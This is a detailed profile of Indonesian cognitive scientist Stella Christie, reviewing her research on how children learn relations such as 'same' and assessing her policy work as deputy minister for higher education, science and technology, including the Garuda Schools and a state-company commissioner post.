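# Stella Christie: from cognitive science to Indonesia's Ministry of Higher Education, Science and Technology

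## Education and first research, 1999 to 2012

Stella Christie is an Indonesian cognitive scientist who studies how children learn to reason about relations. Since 21 October 2024 she has been one of the two deputy ministers at Indonesia's Ministry of Higher Education, Science and Technology, under President Prabowo Subianto. Before that, she spent about twenty-five years studying and doing research in the United States, Canada and China.

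Christie was born in Medan, North Sumatra, in 1979. She went to school in Jakarta and then, on a scholarship, to the Red Cross Nordic United World College, an international boarding school in Norway. She entered Harvard in 1999. Her curriculum vitae from late 2011 lists a year at Fudan University in Shanghai in 2002–03, where she studied Chinese history and literature in a non-degree programme, and a Harvard bachelor's degree in psychology in 2004, magna cum laude with highest honours. Her Chinese-language staff profile, Tsinghua University's *蒋黛兰(Stella Christie)*, lists the same degree and dates. Some press accounts, including The S Media's, call the degree a master's, but neither the CV nor the profile lists one.

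Her honours thesis, *Infants' Knowledge of Structure-Function Correlation*, was about whether babies understand that an object's structure is related to what it can do. Her adviser was Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist best known for experiments on what infants know about objects and number. The thesis won two Harvard prizes, and in 2005 Christie, Spelke and a colleague presented a conference poster on the same question in 18-month-olds. By then she had moved to Northwestern University, near Chicago, for a doctorate under Dedre Gentner, who had studied the psychology of analogy for two decades. Christie finished her doctorate in 2010.

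### Structure-mapping and the trouble with "same"

Nearly all of Christie's work in these years builds on structure-mapping, Gentner's theory of analogy. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) proposed that people understand an analogy by transferring knowledge from a familiar case (the base) to a less familiar one (the target), and that the rules for doing so depend on how the knowledge is organised, not on its subject.

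An old analogy compares the atom to the solar system. A listener knows that the sun is yellow, hot and far heavier than the planets, and that the planets go round it because it attracts them. To understand the comparison, she matches the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons, although they look nothing alike. She ignores what is true of single objects, so she does not conclude that the nucleus is yellow. She keeps the relations, especially those that are connected to each other, as "attracts" and "goes round" are by "because". If she knew only that electrons circle the nucleus, she can now learn from the analogy by guessing that something pulls them towards it.

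The rival account treats comparison as a tally of shared features. In a lecture that Swarthmore College, her later employer, put online on *Listen*, Christie likens this to a Venn diagram, in which one lists the features of each thing and keeps the overlap. A sun and a nucleus share almost no features, so a tally cannot explain the analogy between them. The two accounts also lead to different predictions about children. If comparing means lining up relations, setting two examples side by side should help a child notice a relation that she would miss in either one alone.

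Christie's doctoral thesis, *How Simple is Same*, was about the relation "same", which looks like the easiest relation there is. The test came from animal research. In ordinary matching, an animal sees A and has to pick A over B, which even bees can learn. In 1983 the American psychologist David Premack introduced a harder version, the relational match-to-sample task, in which the sample is a pair, AA, and the right answer is BB rather than CD. In the full task some samples are unlike pairs, and then CD is right. Neither choice repeats anything from the sample, so the only way to match them is by the relation within each pair. Premack reported in passing that children under about four failed, that at four and a half they could match the "same" pairs, and that they might need to be six to manage both kinds. Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017) point out in *Children's representation of abstract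 relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks* that the paper he cited for this was never published.

Young children find "same" hard partly because they notice things before they notice relations between things. In an early conference paper from her doctoral years, *Relational Similarity in Identity Relation*, Christie and Gentner (2007) showed people a card with two identical shapes, such as two circles, and asked which of two other cards was more like it. One had two squares, which matched the relation, and the other had a circle and a triangle, which matched only one shape. The 18 children aged about four and a half chose the card with the shared shape 83% of the time. Eight-year-olds still did so 66% of the time, and the adults, 28 college students, chose the matching relation in only 69% of trials.

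The experimenter tested new groups of about the same size, this time giving the first card an invented name ("Look, this is a truffet") and asking which of the others was also a truffet. Choices of the matching relation rose to 68% in the youngest group, 84% in the eight-year-olds and 91% in the adults. The youngest group's score was not quite reliably better than guessing, but it was far above the 17% scored by the children who heard no name.

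### Learning a new pattern by comparing

*Where Hypotheses Come From* (Christie and Gentner, 2010), which won Christie the *Journal of Cognition and Development*'s award for best article of 2010, studied relations that children, though familiar with "same", had almost certainly never met. Children saw drawings of animals in odd arrangements, such as a black cat directly above an otherwise identical white cat. English has no word for that pattern, so the experimenter called it a "jiggy" and asked the child which of two pictures showed another jiggy. One showed new animals in the same arrangement, for instance a black bird above a white bird. The other showed a familiar animal in a different arrangement.

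The first experiment randomly assigned 26 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds, mostly from well-off white families around Chicago, to two conditions. Children in the solo condition saw one example. Those in the comparison condition saw two side by side, the cats and then a pair of dogs in the same arrangement, both called jiggies. The experimenter asked them, "Can you see why these are both jiggies?" but they didn't have to answer. Over eight trials, the solo children chose the matching arrangement 14% of the time and the comparison children 60%, with no difference between the age groups.

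That is a large effect, though 60% is not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. Comparison broke the children's habit of picking the familiar animal, but most of them did not become good at the task. Of the 28 children in the comparison condition, 12 chose the arrangement on at least seven of the eight trials. Counting shared features does not easily explain even this partial improvement, because the wrong picture contained matches to both examples, so a second example should have made children more likely to choose it.

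Christie and Gentner also tested a simpler explanation, that a child who sees the cats may form two guesses at once, one about cats and one about the arrangement, and the dogs merely rule out the first. If so, it should not matter whether the two examples appear together. They therefore showed 24 more children the examples one after the other, with two quick pictures of everyday objects in between. The children chose the arrangement 13% of the time, no better than with a single example. The pictures might have distracted them, so in a last experiment the researchers dropped the pictures and divided 45 three-year-olds equally among three conditions. The children chose the arrangement 9% of the time with one example, 27% with two in succession and 72% with two together. Ten of the children who had seen the examples in succession also took a memory test and got 98% right, so forgetting did not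 explain the lower score.

However, the sequential groups did not see the examples side by side, and nobody asked them why both were jiggies, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the question. The main conclusion still holds because both get children to compare, but a teacher using the result would want to know which one matters.

Every child in every condition heard a new word, so the word cannot explain the differences between conditions, and the study does not show what children would have done without one. It does show that a new word was not always enough to change what children chose. The solo children heard "jiggy" and had to find another jiggy, but still chose the familiar animal about nine times in ten. An invented name had been enough to shift four-year-olds' choices in the 2007 experiment, but that experiment used plain shapes and the relation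 "same", while this one used attractive animals and a strange arrangement.

### Vancouver, and the study of words

From 2010 to 2012 Christie held a postdoctoral research and teaching fellowship at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, where she worked with Geoffrey Hall and Janet Werker, both specialists in how children learn language, and taught three undergraduate courses a year. She and Gentner were also writing up the work on "same". Her 2011 curriculum vitae lists the manuscript *Sameness is not simple*, and in June 2012 the journal *Cognitive Science* received the paper reporting what became her best-known result from this period.

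Christie and Gentner (2014), in *Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task*, gave Premack's task to children aged about two and a half, just over three, and four and a half. This time the wrong card shared no shape with the sample, so no matching shape competed with the matching relation. The two younger groups still did no better than chance. In the Swarthmore lecture, Christie recalls that she and Gentner had been "absolutely certain" the children would pass and had meant the experiment only as a baseline for something else.

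Each of the four experiments had eight test trials and a different group of children. The table shows the share of trials on which the children chose the matching pair, and an asterisk marks scores reliably above 50%.

| Condition | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help (50 children) | 55% | 56% | 65%* |
| Four practice trials with correction (26) | 50% | 56% | not tested |
| Training on the words "same" and "different" (26) | 53% | 69%* | not tested |
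| Sample called a "truffet" (47) | 65%* | 71%* | 79%* |

The word training copied an experiment with chimpanzees. In 1997 Roger Thompson and colleagues had found that four chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" passed the matching task, while a fifth that had not learned them failed after well over a hundred trials. In the children's version, each child named cards "same" or "different" for a puppet that needed to learn the words. The child was corrected when wrong, and continued until she got five in a row right or had done 24 cards. Then she played the matching game, in which the experimenter never used either word. The three-year-olds passed but the two-year-olds did not, and nearly half of the two-year-olds had never got five cards in a row right.

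The invented word worked without any training, including for the two-year-olds. Christie and Gentner attribute this to comparison. Even very young children assume that things with the same name are the same kind of thing, so a child looking for another truffet has to compare each card with the first, and in doing so she lines up the pairs and notices what they share. In a later interview, Tsinghua University's *Everything is relational*, Christie gives the same account and adds that a relation with a name is easier to recognise in a new setting. Gentner and Christie (2010) had already argued more generally, in *Mutual bootstrapping between language and analogical processing*, that human intelligence rests on a capacity for relations together with symbol systems that strengthen it.

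The evidence that language caused the better performance is strongest for the invented word, "truffet". Children who heard it did better overall than children of the same ages who saw the same cards without hearing it. But the two conditions were separate experiments, without the random assignment of the 2010 study, so an unnoticed difference between the groups could have contributed. The gain is also modest. Two-year-olds who heard the word got about five of eight trials right, where guessing would give four.

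The puppet training is weaker evidence. Besides learning two words, the children looked at up to 24 pairs while an adult pointed out which were alike, and no group did the same sorting without the words. The three-year-olds' advantage over those without the training fell just short of the usual statistical threshold (p = .051). Children who learned the naming game quickly later scored 83% on the matching task, compared with 57% for slower learners. This gap fits the idea that the words helped, but it would also appear if some children understood sameness better to begin with.

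The word may also have helped simply by changing the question. "Which of these is also a truffet?" replaced a question about which card was "more like" the sample, and a three-year-old may not think two circles are "like" two squares in any way an adult cares about. Kroupin and Carey, in *Why Would 'Same' Go With 'Same'?*, gave children explicit instructions for the task, and even the three-year-olds passed. Christie and Gentner had anticipated this objection, answering that four practice trials with correction had not helped, and that three-year-olds passed under the ordinary instructions after playing the puppet game. The first answer has some force, but the second is weaker because several minutes of sorting cards into "same" and "different" gave the children a strong hint about the next game. The words changed what the children did in either case, but the 2014 data do not show whether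 the words gave them a new ability or directed one they already had.

Hochmann and colleagues raised a different problem. Christie and Gentner had used only "same" pairs as samples in the 2014 study, to avoid overloading the children, so a child who favoured cards with two identical shapes would get everything right without matching one relation to another. When Hochmann and colleagues used both "same" and "different" pairs as samples, three- and four-year-olds failed, and children did not succeed robustly until age six.

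Gentner's laboratory has since replied, without Christie. In *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different*, Shivaram, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave 79 four-year-olds the 2014 materials with "same" samples only, "different" samples only, or a mixture. The scores were nearly identical, at 67%, 66% and 68%, so the "choose same" shortcut does not seem to explain the original result for four-year-olds. Shivaram and colleagues suggest that their version was easier than Hochmann's because it had plainer shapes and a tidier layout. They did not repeat the invented-word experiment with younger children, which bears most directly on language. They asked the four-year-olds to explain their choices. In a second experiment with 31 children, those who used "same" or "different" in both explanations had scored 98%, and those who used neither word had scored 58%. Some of the children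 who used neither word did well, so a child can evidently pass the test without saying the words.

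## Research and teaching at Swarthmore and Tsinghua, 2012 to 2024

In 2012 Christie became an assistant professor at Swarthmore College, a small liberal arts college near Philadelphia. She ran its Cognition and Development Lab, where she and her students studied how infants and children learn concepts and words. She spent 2015–16 as a visiting scholar at Stanford, and in 2016 she was nominated for the James S. McDonnell Understanding Human Cognition award.

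Christie described her work in a lunchtime talk that Swarthmore College posted online as *Psychologist Stella Christie on Why We Must Fail* (2017). She recalled that a prospective student, after hearing her explain her research, concluded that she didn't help people. Christie agreed, and told the audience, "The only thing I study is how people think."

Much of that thinking still concerned the matching task, in which two- and three-year-olds had failed to match AA with BB. In her earlier lecture on comparison at Swarthmore College, Christie contrasted their failure with a new finding that ducklings could do something very similar. After imprinting on a pair of identical objects, the ducklings preferred new identical pairs. Christie argued that children could learn the relation quickly if they had something to compare. When she showed children of that age two sample pairs instead of one and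 encouraged them to compare, they chose the matching pair more often than chance.

A theory of learning also has to explain why children would compare things without an experimenter prompting them. Christie proposed two everyday triggers. One was hearing two things called by the same name, as in the 2014 language study. The other was noticing that two objects look alike, for which she could draw on an ape study whose results she and her colleagues had not expected.

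### Children, apes and the stacked boxes

In a 2016 *Current Biology* paper, *Sensitivity to Relational Similarity and Object Similarity in Apes and Children*, Christie, Gentner and colleagues tested one possible explanation for why people reason about relations far better than other apes do. Asked "duck is to duckling as tiger is to what?", preschoolers often choose another duckling instead of a cub, because they match the object and miss the relation. If apes pay even more attention to appearance, that might hide some of their ability to reason about relations.

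Twenty-four three-year-olds took part, along with seven chimpanzees, five bonobos and six orangutans. Each participant saw two identical three-tiered boxes side by side, with a lidded container on each tier. The experimenter hid a toy (food, for the apes) in one container of the first box, and the participant had to find its counterpart in the second. The counterpart was always on the same tier for half of the participants, while for the rest it was one tier lower, or on the top tier if the first item was on the bottom.

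Both rules were perfectly regular, so participants who ignored relative position should have found them equally hard. After each search, participants also returned to the first box to retrieve the original item, which showed whether they remembered where it was.

In a second phase, the three containers in each box looked different: a red and black lacquer bowl, a green metal container with a conical lid, and a yellow tin. The second box held the same three kinds in a different order, so that a lookalike container was always in the correct position under the shifted rule. Anyone who went by appearance would now do well under the shifted rule and badly under the same-height rule.

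The table shows the share of correct searches. Guessing would give 33%.

| Participants | Identical containers, same height | Identical containers, shifted | Distinct containers, same height | Distinct containers, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 21% | 28% | 70% |
| Chimpanzees and bonobos | 45% | 24% | 31% | 33% |
| Orangutans | 39% | 33% | 41% | 26% |

With identical containers, children, chimpanzees and bonobos did better when the two boxes lined up. The advantage appeared within the first three trials, so they did not need to learn it during the game. The orangutans showed no reliable advantage, but they also did poorly on the memory check and may not have understood the task.

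With the distinct containers, the children's scores reversed. Those on the shifted rule rose from 21% to 70%, because the lookalikes now led them to the toy, while those on the same-height rule fell to chance. The lookalikes did not help the chimpanzees and bonobos in this way. Christie and colleagues found that the children were the more concrete thinkers, though they had suspected the apes would be.

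The chimpanzees and bonobos on the same-height rule also got worse, dropping from 45% to 31%, which is no better than guessing, so the results don't show that the apes kept following the relation while the children were distracted from it. The apes remembered the original hiding place very well, so the new containers had evidently disturbed them in some way. The study shows that they did not use matching objects as a guide, at least within 18 trials, though the researchers expected that they would have learned to with more practice. The sample was also small, with six chimpanzees and bonobos on each rule. An earlier experiment with baboons provides some support. In that experiment, 6 of 29 baboons learned the matching task after at least 15,000 trials each, and five of them then took a version with competing object matches and showed no tendency to choose them.

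Focusing on similar-looking objects makes three-year-olds fail at matching relations, but Christie and colleagues argue that it also helps humans become the species best at relations. Similar-looking objects, they say, give children a reason to compare. They cite an experiment by Gentner and Laura Namy in which four-year-olds who learned that a bicycle was a "dax" applied the word to a pair of round glasses, which looked like the wheels, and not to a skateboard. Children who saw a bicycle and a tricycle, both called daxes, chose the skateboard. The bicycle and tricycle looked alike enough to prompt a comparison, which drew the children's attention to what they were for. Christie (2020) later centred a review on this idea, arguing that noticing similar objects is crucial for learning to notice similar relations.

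### The Child Cognition Center

In 2018 Christie became a tenured associate professor at Swarthmore and moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing at the same rank. Tsinghua made her a full professor in 2022. She founded its Child Cognition Center, one of ten laboratories in the Tsinghua Laboratory of Brain and Intelligence, an institute for brain science and AI that the university set up in 2017.

In a 2024 advertisement for a laboratory manager, the Tsinghua Child Cognition Center called itself one of the largest centres of its kind in China. Its researchers could use the institute's brain scanners and work with its marmosets, small monkeys that were another species Christie could compare with children. Her listed interests had widened to include how AI systems abstract relations.

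The centre tests children in Beijing and online, and according to Tsinghua University it has a database of developmental information from 18,000 families. Christie's earlier experiments had used a few dozen children at a time. Such a database makes it easier to find children of a particular age or background, which is often the slow part of this research, though it does not make any one experiment larger.

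In 2024 she joined the governing board of the Cognitive Science Society, the field's main international association, for a term that runs to August 2030. The society's members elect all but one of the board's sixteen members. Tsinghua University describes her as the first board member from a Chinese university. She also served on the editorial boards of several journals, including *Cognitive Psychology*, and from 2021 was a main organiser of a summer school in computational and theoretical neuroscience.

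### Play, parents and other people

Christie's later work moved from studying comparison in a card game to studying it in children's everyday lives. Part of it concerned social relations. A child who wants to know whom to help, for example, has to know who is friends with whom. In *Structure Mapping for Social Learning* (2017), she applied Gentner's theory to this kind of learning.

In *Children Prefer Diverse Samples for Inductive Reasoning in the Social Domain* (2016), Christie and Alexander Noyes examined what evidence children look for before they generalise. Christie illustrated the problem to an audience at Swarthmore College by asking whether, to learn about all animals from a single group, they should pick a group with many kinds of animal or only one kind. Adults pick the varied group without much thought. Noyes and Christie found that children also prefer varied samples when the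 question is about people.

In *Why Play Equals Learning* (2021), Christie proposed that comparison is one way children learn from play. In an interview with Tsinghua University, she gave the example of a child on a slide, who can go up or down in several ways and compare them. She also wrote with colleagues about how to design city spaces for children. In 2022, she and her students published a paper on parents' use of analogy in explanations. They also wrote articles in Chinese that year on play, creativity and why small children keep asking "why".

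Christie's advice for schools follows from the same idea. A pupil who can work out 2/4 may still get stuck when sharing two apples among four friends, because the pupil does not see that the two problems are the same. Christie recommends that teachers put such problems side by side, and she cites research in which pupils learned mathematics better when their teachers used comparison.

Moving to Beijing also gave Christie a reason to study culture. Psychologists have long reported that people in East Asia attend more to context and to the relations in a scene than people in the West, who focus more on single objects. She reviewed cross-cultural work on analogy in 2020, and in 2021 she and Jinhan Zhang asked whether this "holistic" style is the same as relational thinking. The answer matters for her theory because much of the evidence that young children prefer objects comes from American children.

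### Learned or inborn?

In the interview with Tsinghua University, Christie concludes, "Our relational prowess is learned, not inborn." She says children first attend to concrete things, and years of comparing those things, with help from language, make them good at relations. She put it more strongly in her 2017 talk, saying that two- and three-year-olds "don't know" what "same" is.

The ape study supports a weaker conclusion. Three-year-olds beat chimpanzees and bonobos when the containers were identical, and Christie and colleagues allowed that children may have a biological advantage as well as one from language and culture. The apes had learned no symbols, yet they used relative position, so some relational ability can develop without language. The university's feature on her work slightly understates the difference by calling children and apes "more-or-less comparable", when the children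 scored 68% and the apes 45%.

Much also depends on what children learn. In *Learning same and different relations*, Gentner, Shao and colleagues (2021) argue that people are born with a powerful process for aligning and comparing examples, and use it to learn relations such as "same". This position is more defensible than the slogan. Their main evidence is that some tests of sameness are much harder than others. Ten-month-olds can match an object to an identical one, years before children pass the relational matching task. They argue that this gap should not exist if babies were born with a ready-made concept of sameness.

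The results that are hardest to reconcile with this view come from a different version of the matching task, in which the child has to work out what makes a toy play music. The experimenter puts four pairs of blocks on a box, one pair at a time. In one condition only the two identical pairs set off the music, and in the other only the two mismatched pairs do. The child then chooses between an identical pair and a mismatched pair, both made up of new blocks, so the child can't rely on the colours or shapes of the earlier ones.

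American toddlers pass this test at 18 to 30 months, then do worse at around three. In 2019 Alexandra Carstensen and colleagues compared nearly 400 children in the United States and China. UC San Diego's *Culture Shapes How We Learn to Reason?* reported that the youngest did about equally well in both countries, but that by three the Chinese children were ahead, having shown no such decline.

South Korea made a useful third case because its language and culture share features with both. In *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures*, Carstensen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 28 of 41 Korean toddlers (68%) chose correctly when identical pairs made the music, compared with 25 of 50 when mismatched pairs made it. Among three-year-olds, 59 of 100 chose correctly across the two conditions, which was not clearly better than guessing. By age four, about four in five children passed in both Korea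 and the United States. The American result was the first direct evidence that children there recover.

The Korean toddlers' results are weaker evidence of an early concept than the 68% suggests. Half of those who had seen mismatched pairs make music still chose the identical pair, so the two groups differed by only 18 percentage points. With 91 children making one choice each, chance could produce that gap. Some toddlers may simply have liked matching blocks. That preference is a weaker explanation for the American toddlers' results, because they had also learned the "different" rule.

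Carstensen and colleagues explain the whole pattern with what they call a rational learner account. Toddlers can consider either that a particular block makes the music or that a relation between blocks does, and they have no strong expectation either way. Experience then teaches them which kind of explanation to expect. American children learn many names for objects and start to look for explanations in objects, so they overlook a relation they are able to see. Mandarin-speaking children hear and learn more verbs, which may keep their attention on how things relate.

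To test for such expectations, the researchers made a version with two possible answers, in which one block appeared in both of the pairs that made music. At three, American children had favoured the answer based on the block and Chinese children the one based on the relation. Korean children split almost evenly, with 29 of 55 choosing the relation. They may have had no preference or been guessing, though Carstensen and colleagues think guessing unlikely. Another study gives some further support to the explanation from nouns, as Korean three-year-olds with better grammar did better on the music task and those with larger vocabularies did worse. But all of this evidence is correlational, and differences in parenting, attention or self-control could also be responsible.

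Gentner and colleagues have a different explanation for the toddlers' success. In the music task, a child sees several pairs in quick succession and wants to know how the toy works, so she is likely to compare the pairs and may form the idea of sameness on the spot. In the standard task, she sees only one sample and needs to have the idea already. The same reasoning applies to babies, who in some experiments look longer at a mismatched pair after a series of matched ones. Infants' grasp of "same" seems narrower than an adult's. Hochmann (2022), in *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy*, found that 10- to 12-month-olds could recognise that four syllables were the same and apply this to new sequences, but failed with five or six.

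This explains why toddlers can pass one test and fail another, but it cannot by itself explain the dip, because American three-year-olds get the same series of pairs as the toddlers and do worse. To explain the dip, Gentner and colleagues need the other half of their theory, that attention to individual objects gets in the way of noticing relations. The two sides are close on this point, since Christie and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that the focus on objects is not inborn and that learning the names of things may strengthen it.

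Christie and Carstensen's group still disagree about what failing the standard task means. Christie took it to show that young children lacked the concept, while Carstensen and colleagues think an older child who fails may have the concept but not think to use it. A recent experiment with older children, reported in Zhu's (2025) *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership*, fits the second view. Four-year-olds asked to match, for example, two different-looking cats with two frogs were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Another group heard the animals' names during practice and then scored 76%. Eight practice trials are unlikely to have taught them what "same" means, so they probably learned from the names what to look at.

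None of these experiments shows that the concept is inborn. An 18-month-old has had a year and a half to learn it, and both sides think experience shapes what happens next. The Chinese children's results are a more specific problem for Christie. On the music task, the Chinese three-year-olds favoured relations and did better than the Americans. If a strong preference for objects prompts children to compare, and comparing leads them to relations, children without that preference should learn relations more slowly.

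They also suggest that the ape study's finding that children are more object-minded than apes may not hold everywhere. The children in that study were probably American, since Northwestern's ethics board approved their testing. Giving the stacked boxes to three-year-olds in Beijing would test this directly.

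## Deputy minister since October 2024

In October 2024 Indonesia's new president, Prabowo Subianto, split the education ministry into three ministries, one for schools, one for culture, and one for universities and science. Christie became a deputy minister in the last of these on 21 October, the same day Satryo Soemantri Brodjonegoro took office as its minister. *Veteran reformer appointed Indonesian higher education minister* (Times Higher Education, 2024) describes him as "the ultimate insider". He had run the government's higher education directorate from 1999 to 2007 and later chaired the Indonesian Academy of Sciences.

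Satryo served for four months. Brian Yuliarto, a nanomaterials researcher from the Bandung Institute of Technology, replaced him on 19 February 2025. Christie and the other deputy minister, Fauzan, stayed on.

### What a deputy minister can decide

Prabowo set out the ministry's structure on 8 November 2024 in Presidential Regulation 189 of 2024. The president appoints and dismisses deputy ministers, but they answer to the minister. Christie's job is to help him make policy, carry it out, and coordinate work that involves several of the ministry's main divisions.

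The regulation gives a deputy minister no power to make decisions on her own. The directors general for higher education, for research and development, and for science and technology answer to the minister. He also decides how the divisions work together, sets up new operating units (with the consent of the minister for the civil service) and reports to the president. One article describes the minister and his deputies as a single leadership, so Christie can speak for the ministry, but only the minister can sign its regulations. A proposal in one of her speeches may therefore not have become policy.

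There is also no published division of work between the two deputies. The internal rules of the ministry (Kemdiktisaintek), *Organisasi dan Tata Kerja Kementerian Pendidikan Tinggi, Sains, dan Teknologi* (2024), repeat the same general job description, and the ministry's website gives Christie and Fauzan identical titles. Her portfolio has to be inferred from her public work, most of which has concerned the Garuda Schools, research and foreign partnerships. In late 2026 she also presented the government's plan for free state universities. In October 2026 she urged universities to follow developments in AI when preparing their graduates, as reported in Antara News' *Deputy minister urges universities to navigate AI preparing graduates* (2026).

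### The Garuda Schools

The Garuda Schools are selective secondary schools that prepare pupils for leading universities in Indonesia and abroad, with an emphasis on science and mathematics. The higher education ministry runs them even though they are secondary schools. The 2024 regulation already provided for selective science schools and required the minister to coordinate with his colleague in charge of ordinary schools.

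Christie is the programme's most visible advocate, though she credits the idea to Prabowo. In VOI's *Garuda School 2026, the Government Matangkan Teacher Procurement* (January 2026), she calls the schools a way to develop scientific talent among high-achieving children from across the country. The government aimed to build at least 20 new schools by 2029 and to support 80 existing ones, known as Transformation schools. The combined target of 100 was unchanged in October 2026, according to Harian Jogja's *Dua Tahun Prabowo-Gibran, Jalan Mendunia Terbuka Lewat Sekolah Garuda* (2026).

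This is the part of Christie's work that the government has most clearly turned into policy. Prabowo issued a regulation on the schools in 2025, and Brian signed the ministry's own regulation, *Organisasi dan Tata Kerja Sekolah Menengah Atas Unggul Garuda Baru* (Kemdiktisaintek, 2025), on 23 December that year. The ministry's regulation created seven new schools, in East Belitung, South Central Timor, South Konawe, Bulungan, Manokwari, Rejang Lebong and Mempawah. They cover the last three years of school, and their curriculum is based on national standards with additional material. Their heads report to the director general of science and technology, so Christie is not in the formal chain of command.

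The first four schools on that list were due to open in 2026. In mid-January the ministry was still discussing whether to transfer experienced teachers to them or hire new ones. It is unclear how many of the schools were teaching pupils by the end of the year. Even if all four opened on schedule, the government would have to open another 16 in three years to reach its target.

The Transformation schools could show results sooner because they already had pupils. According to TVRINews, Christie said at a meeting with the United States embassy in Jakarta that the number of pupils from 12 of these schools admitted to the world's top 100 universities had risen by 150%. In August 2026, Liputan6's *388 Siswa Sekolah Unggul Garuda Lolos Kampus Dunia, Ada Oxford hingga Berkeley* (2026) reported that universities around the world had admitted 388 Garuda pupils, a sharp increase from the year before.

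These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the schools teach better. The programme's legal basis dates only from 2025, so pupils who won places by mid-2026 had probably spent much of their schooling outside it. Help with applications, or more pupils applying, could raise admissions quickly without better teaching. A better test, closer to Christie's own experiments, would compare the 12 schools with others that had equally strong pupils but no support.

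Christie and the embassy also discussed the timing of the Garuda Scholarship, which helps pupils study abroad. If its selection finishes after American universities' deadlines, a pupil can lose a place while waiting to hear about funding. They agreed that the scholarship and admissions calendars needed to match.

A more basic objection is that the programme favours a few students. A hundred schools can take only a small fraction of Indonesia's teenagers, and those they select are already doing well. When Prabowo split the old ministry in 2024, James Chin, an Asia specialist at the University of Tasmania, told Times Higher Education that the country's biggest education problem was its primary and secondary schools, some of which, on the outer islands, were "really in bad shape". The Garuda Schools, which Chin was not discussing, do not address most of that problem.

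The choice of sites is a partial answer, since none of the seven new schools is on Java, the most populous and best-served island, and several are in remote districts. But a boarding school in Timor helps children from Timor only if they get in, and a national competition for places could fill it with pupils from richer cities. Who gets the places would therefore be a better measure of fairness than the schools' locations. The Transformation schools may matter more in the long run, because there will be four times as many of them and their teachers could pass on what they learn.

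### Research

Christie draws on her experience as a scientist in her proposals for research. In Antara News' *Wamendiktisaintek paparkan strategi pembangunan budaya ilmiah unggul*, she argues that good science needs both competition and collaboration, and that researchers need incentives to do either. She wants direct financial support for the scientists who lead projects, and says such incentives amount to 15–20% of total research funding in China.

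She also wants less paperwork, arguing that researchers know their subjects best and administration should make their work easier. Universities would help researchers present their results. Grant proposals would go through double-blind review, in which reviewers and applicants do not know each other's identities.

Double-blind review would make it harder for reviewers to favour a famous professor or a friend. But funders usually want to know whether applicants can do the work, which is hard to judge without knowing who they are. In a small field, reviewers may also guess who the applicants are. One compromise would be to score the idea first and reveal the team afterwards.

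Christie presented all of this as a strategy and did not indicate that the ministry had adopted it. She said the incentives and the review system would need regulations and laws agreed with other parts of government, and that universities would have to simplify their own procedures. The ministry makes policy for science in general, but under the 2024 regulation it carries out that policy only in universities.

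### China and the United States

China is Christie's main model for Indonesian science. In January 2026, at a meeting in Indonesia on the two countries' academic ties, she said she had made more than five official visits to China within the year. According to President University's *Vice Minister Stella Christie Highlights Research, Industry Collaboration* (2026), she also said that Indonesia had spent much of its research funding on work with Chinese universities, though she gave no total. She pointed out that both companies and the government fund research in China.

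She made the fullest case in September 2026, at a summit in Jakarta for about 200 representatives of Indonesian universities and colleges and more than 20 Chinese companies. In Xinhua's *Indonesian official says broad prospects for industry-academia-research cooperation between Indonesia, China* (2026), she notes that nine of the top ten institutions in that year's Nature Index, a ranking based on papers in leading science journals, were Chinese. She credits decades of heavy investment and close ties between universities and industry. She argues that Indonesia should learn from this and move from relying on natural resources to an economy built on technology and skilled workers.

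The ranking is good evidence that Chinese institutions produce a great deal of research, but it cannot show which policies were responsible or whether they would work in a country that spends far less. Christie gave a more modest example of cooperation, a partnership between Jakarta State Polytechnic and Guangxi LiuGong, a maker of construction machinery. She also hoped that China could help train people for renewable energy, where Indonesia has large resources but too few skilled workers. Training technicians is a more immediate goal than catching up in basic science, and probably an easier one.

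Christie shares responsibility for China with the minister, Brian. Antara News' *Minister pushes RI-China higher education, industry collaboration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he called for closer work between Indonesia's and China's universities and industries.

Her work with the United States has focused on the Garuda Schools. At the embassy meeting she proposed bringing in guest teachers from the United States, including the best graduates of its universities, and sending Indonesian teachers and school heads to visit American schools. They also discussed pupil exchanges. The embassy's acting head said the embassy had already introduced the programme to some American schools through online workshops and visits. The guest-teacher scheme was still a proposal, and Christie invited the embassy to think about how it might work.

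### Free state universities

In September 2026 Prabowo directed that state education be free up to and including university. According to Antara News' *Ministry outlines four challenges for free public university* (2026), Christie told members of parliament on 25 November that this posed four problems: finding lasting funding, reaching the right students, allowing for differences between regions, and preventing misuse of a large public budget.

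On the second problem, Christie said the aim was not to make university free "for the sake of being free", but to give people who could not afford it a chance of a good education. Abolishing fees for everyone would also pay for students whose families can afford them, while helping only poorer students would be closer to a large scholarship scheme. She also said the plan might extend beyond state universities in some regions, presumably where there are few of them. She outlined "ideal", "moderate" and "essential" versions of the plan, which the ministry was still preparing.

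### The Pertamina Hulu Energi post

In July 2025 Christie took a second job, on the board of commissioners of Pertamina Hulu Energi, the oil and gas exploration and production arm of the state company Pertamina. Commissioners supervise an Indonesian company's directors but do not run the business.

Christie joined the board before 15 July, more likely as a commissioner than as president commissioner, the chair of the board. Some accounts describe her as president commissioner from 15 July, but Suhenda (2025), in *Concerns mount over deputy ministers' concurrent positions in SOEs*, had already reported on 13 July that she had become a commissioner after a recent shareholder meeting. Literasi Hukum's *33 deputy ministers holding concurrent positions constitutional court ruling a setback* also describes her as a commissioner, and the president commissioner in December 2026 was the pollster Denny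 JA, according to Nugraha (2026), in *PHE Community Diluncurkan, Ajak Mitra Kerja Tumbuh Bersama*.

Christie's appointment was part of a wider practice. By then 30 of Prabowo's 56 deputy ministers were also commissioners, many of them at large state companies. Yassar Aulia of Indonesia Corruption Watch, a campaign group, told Suhenda that the appointments were a sign of the government's weak commitment to fighting corruption.

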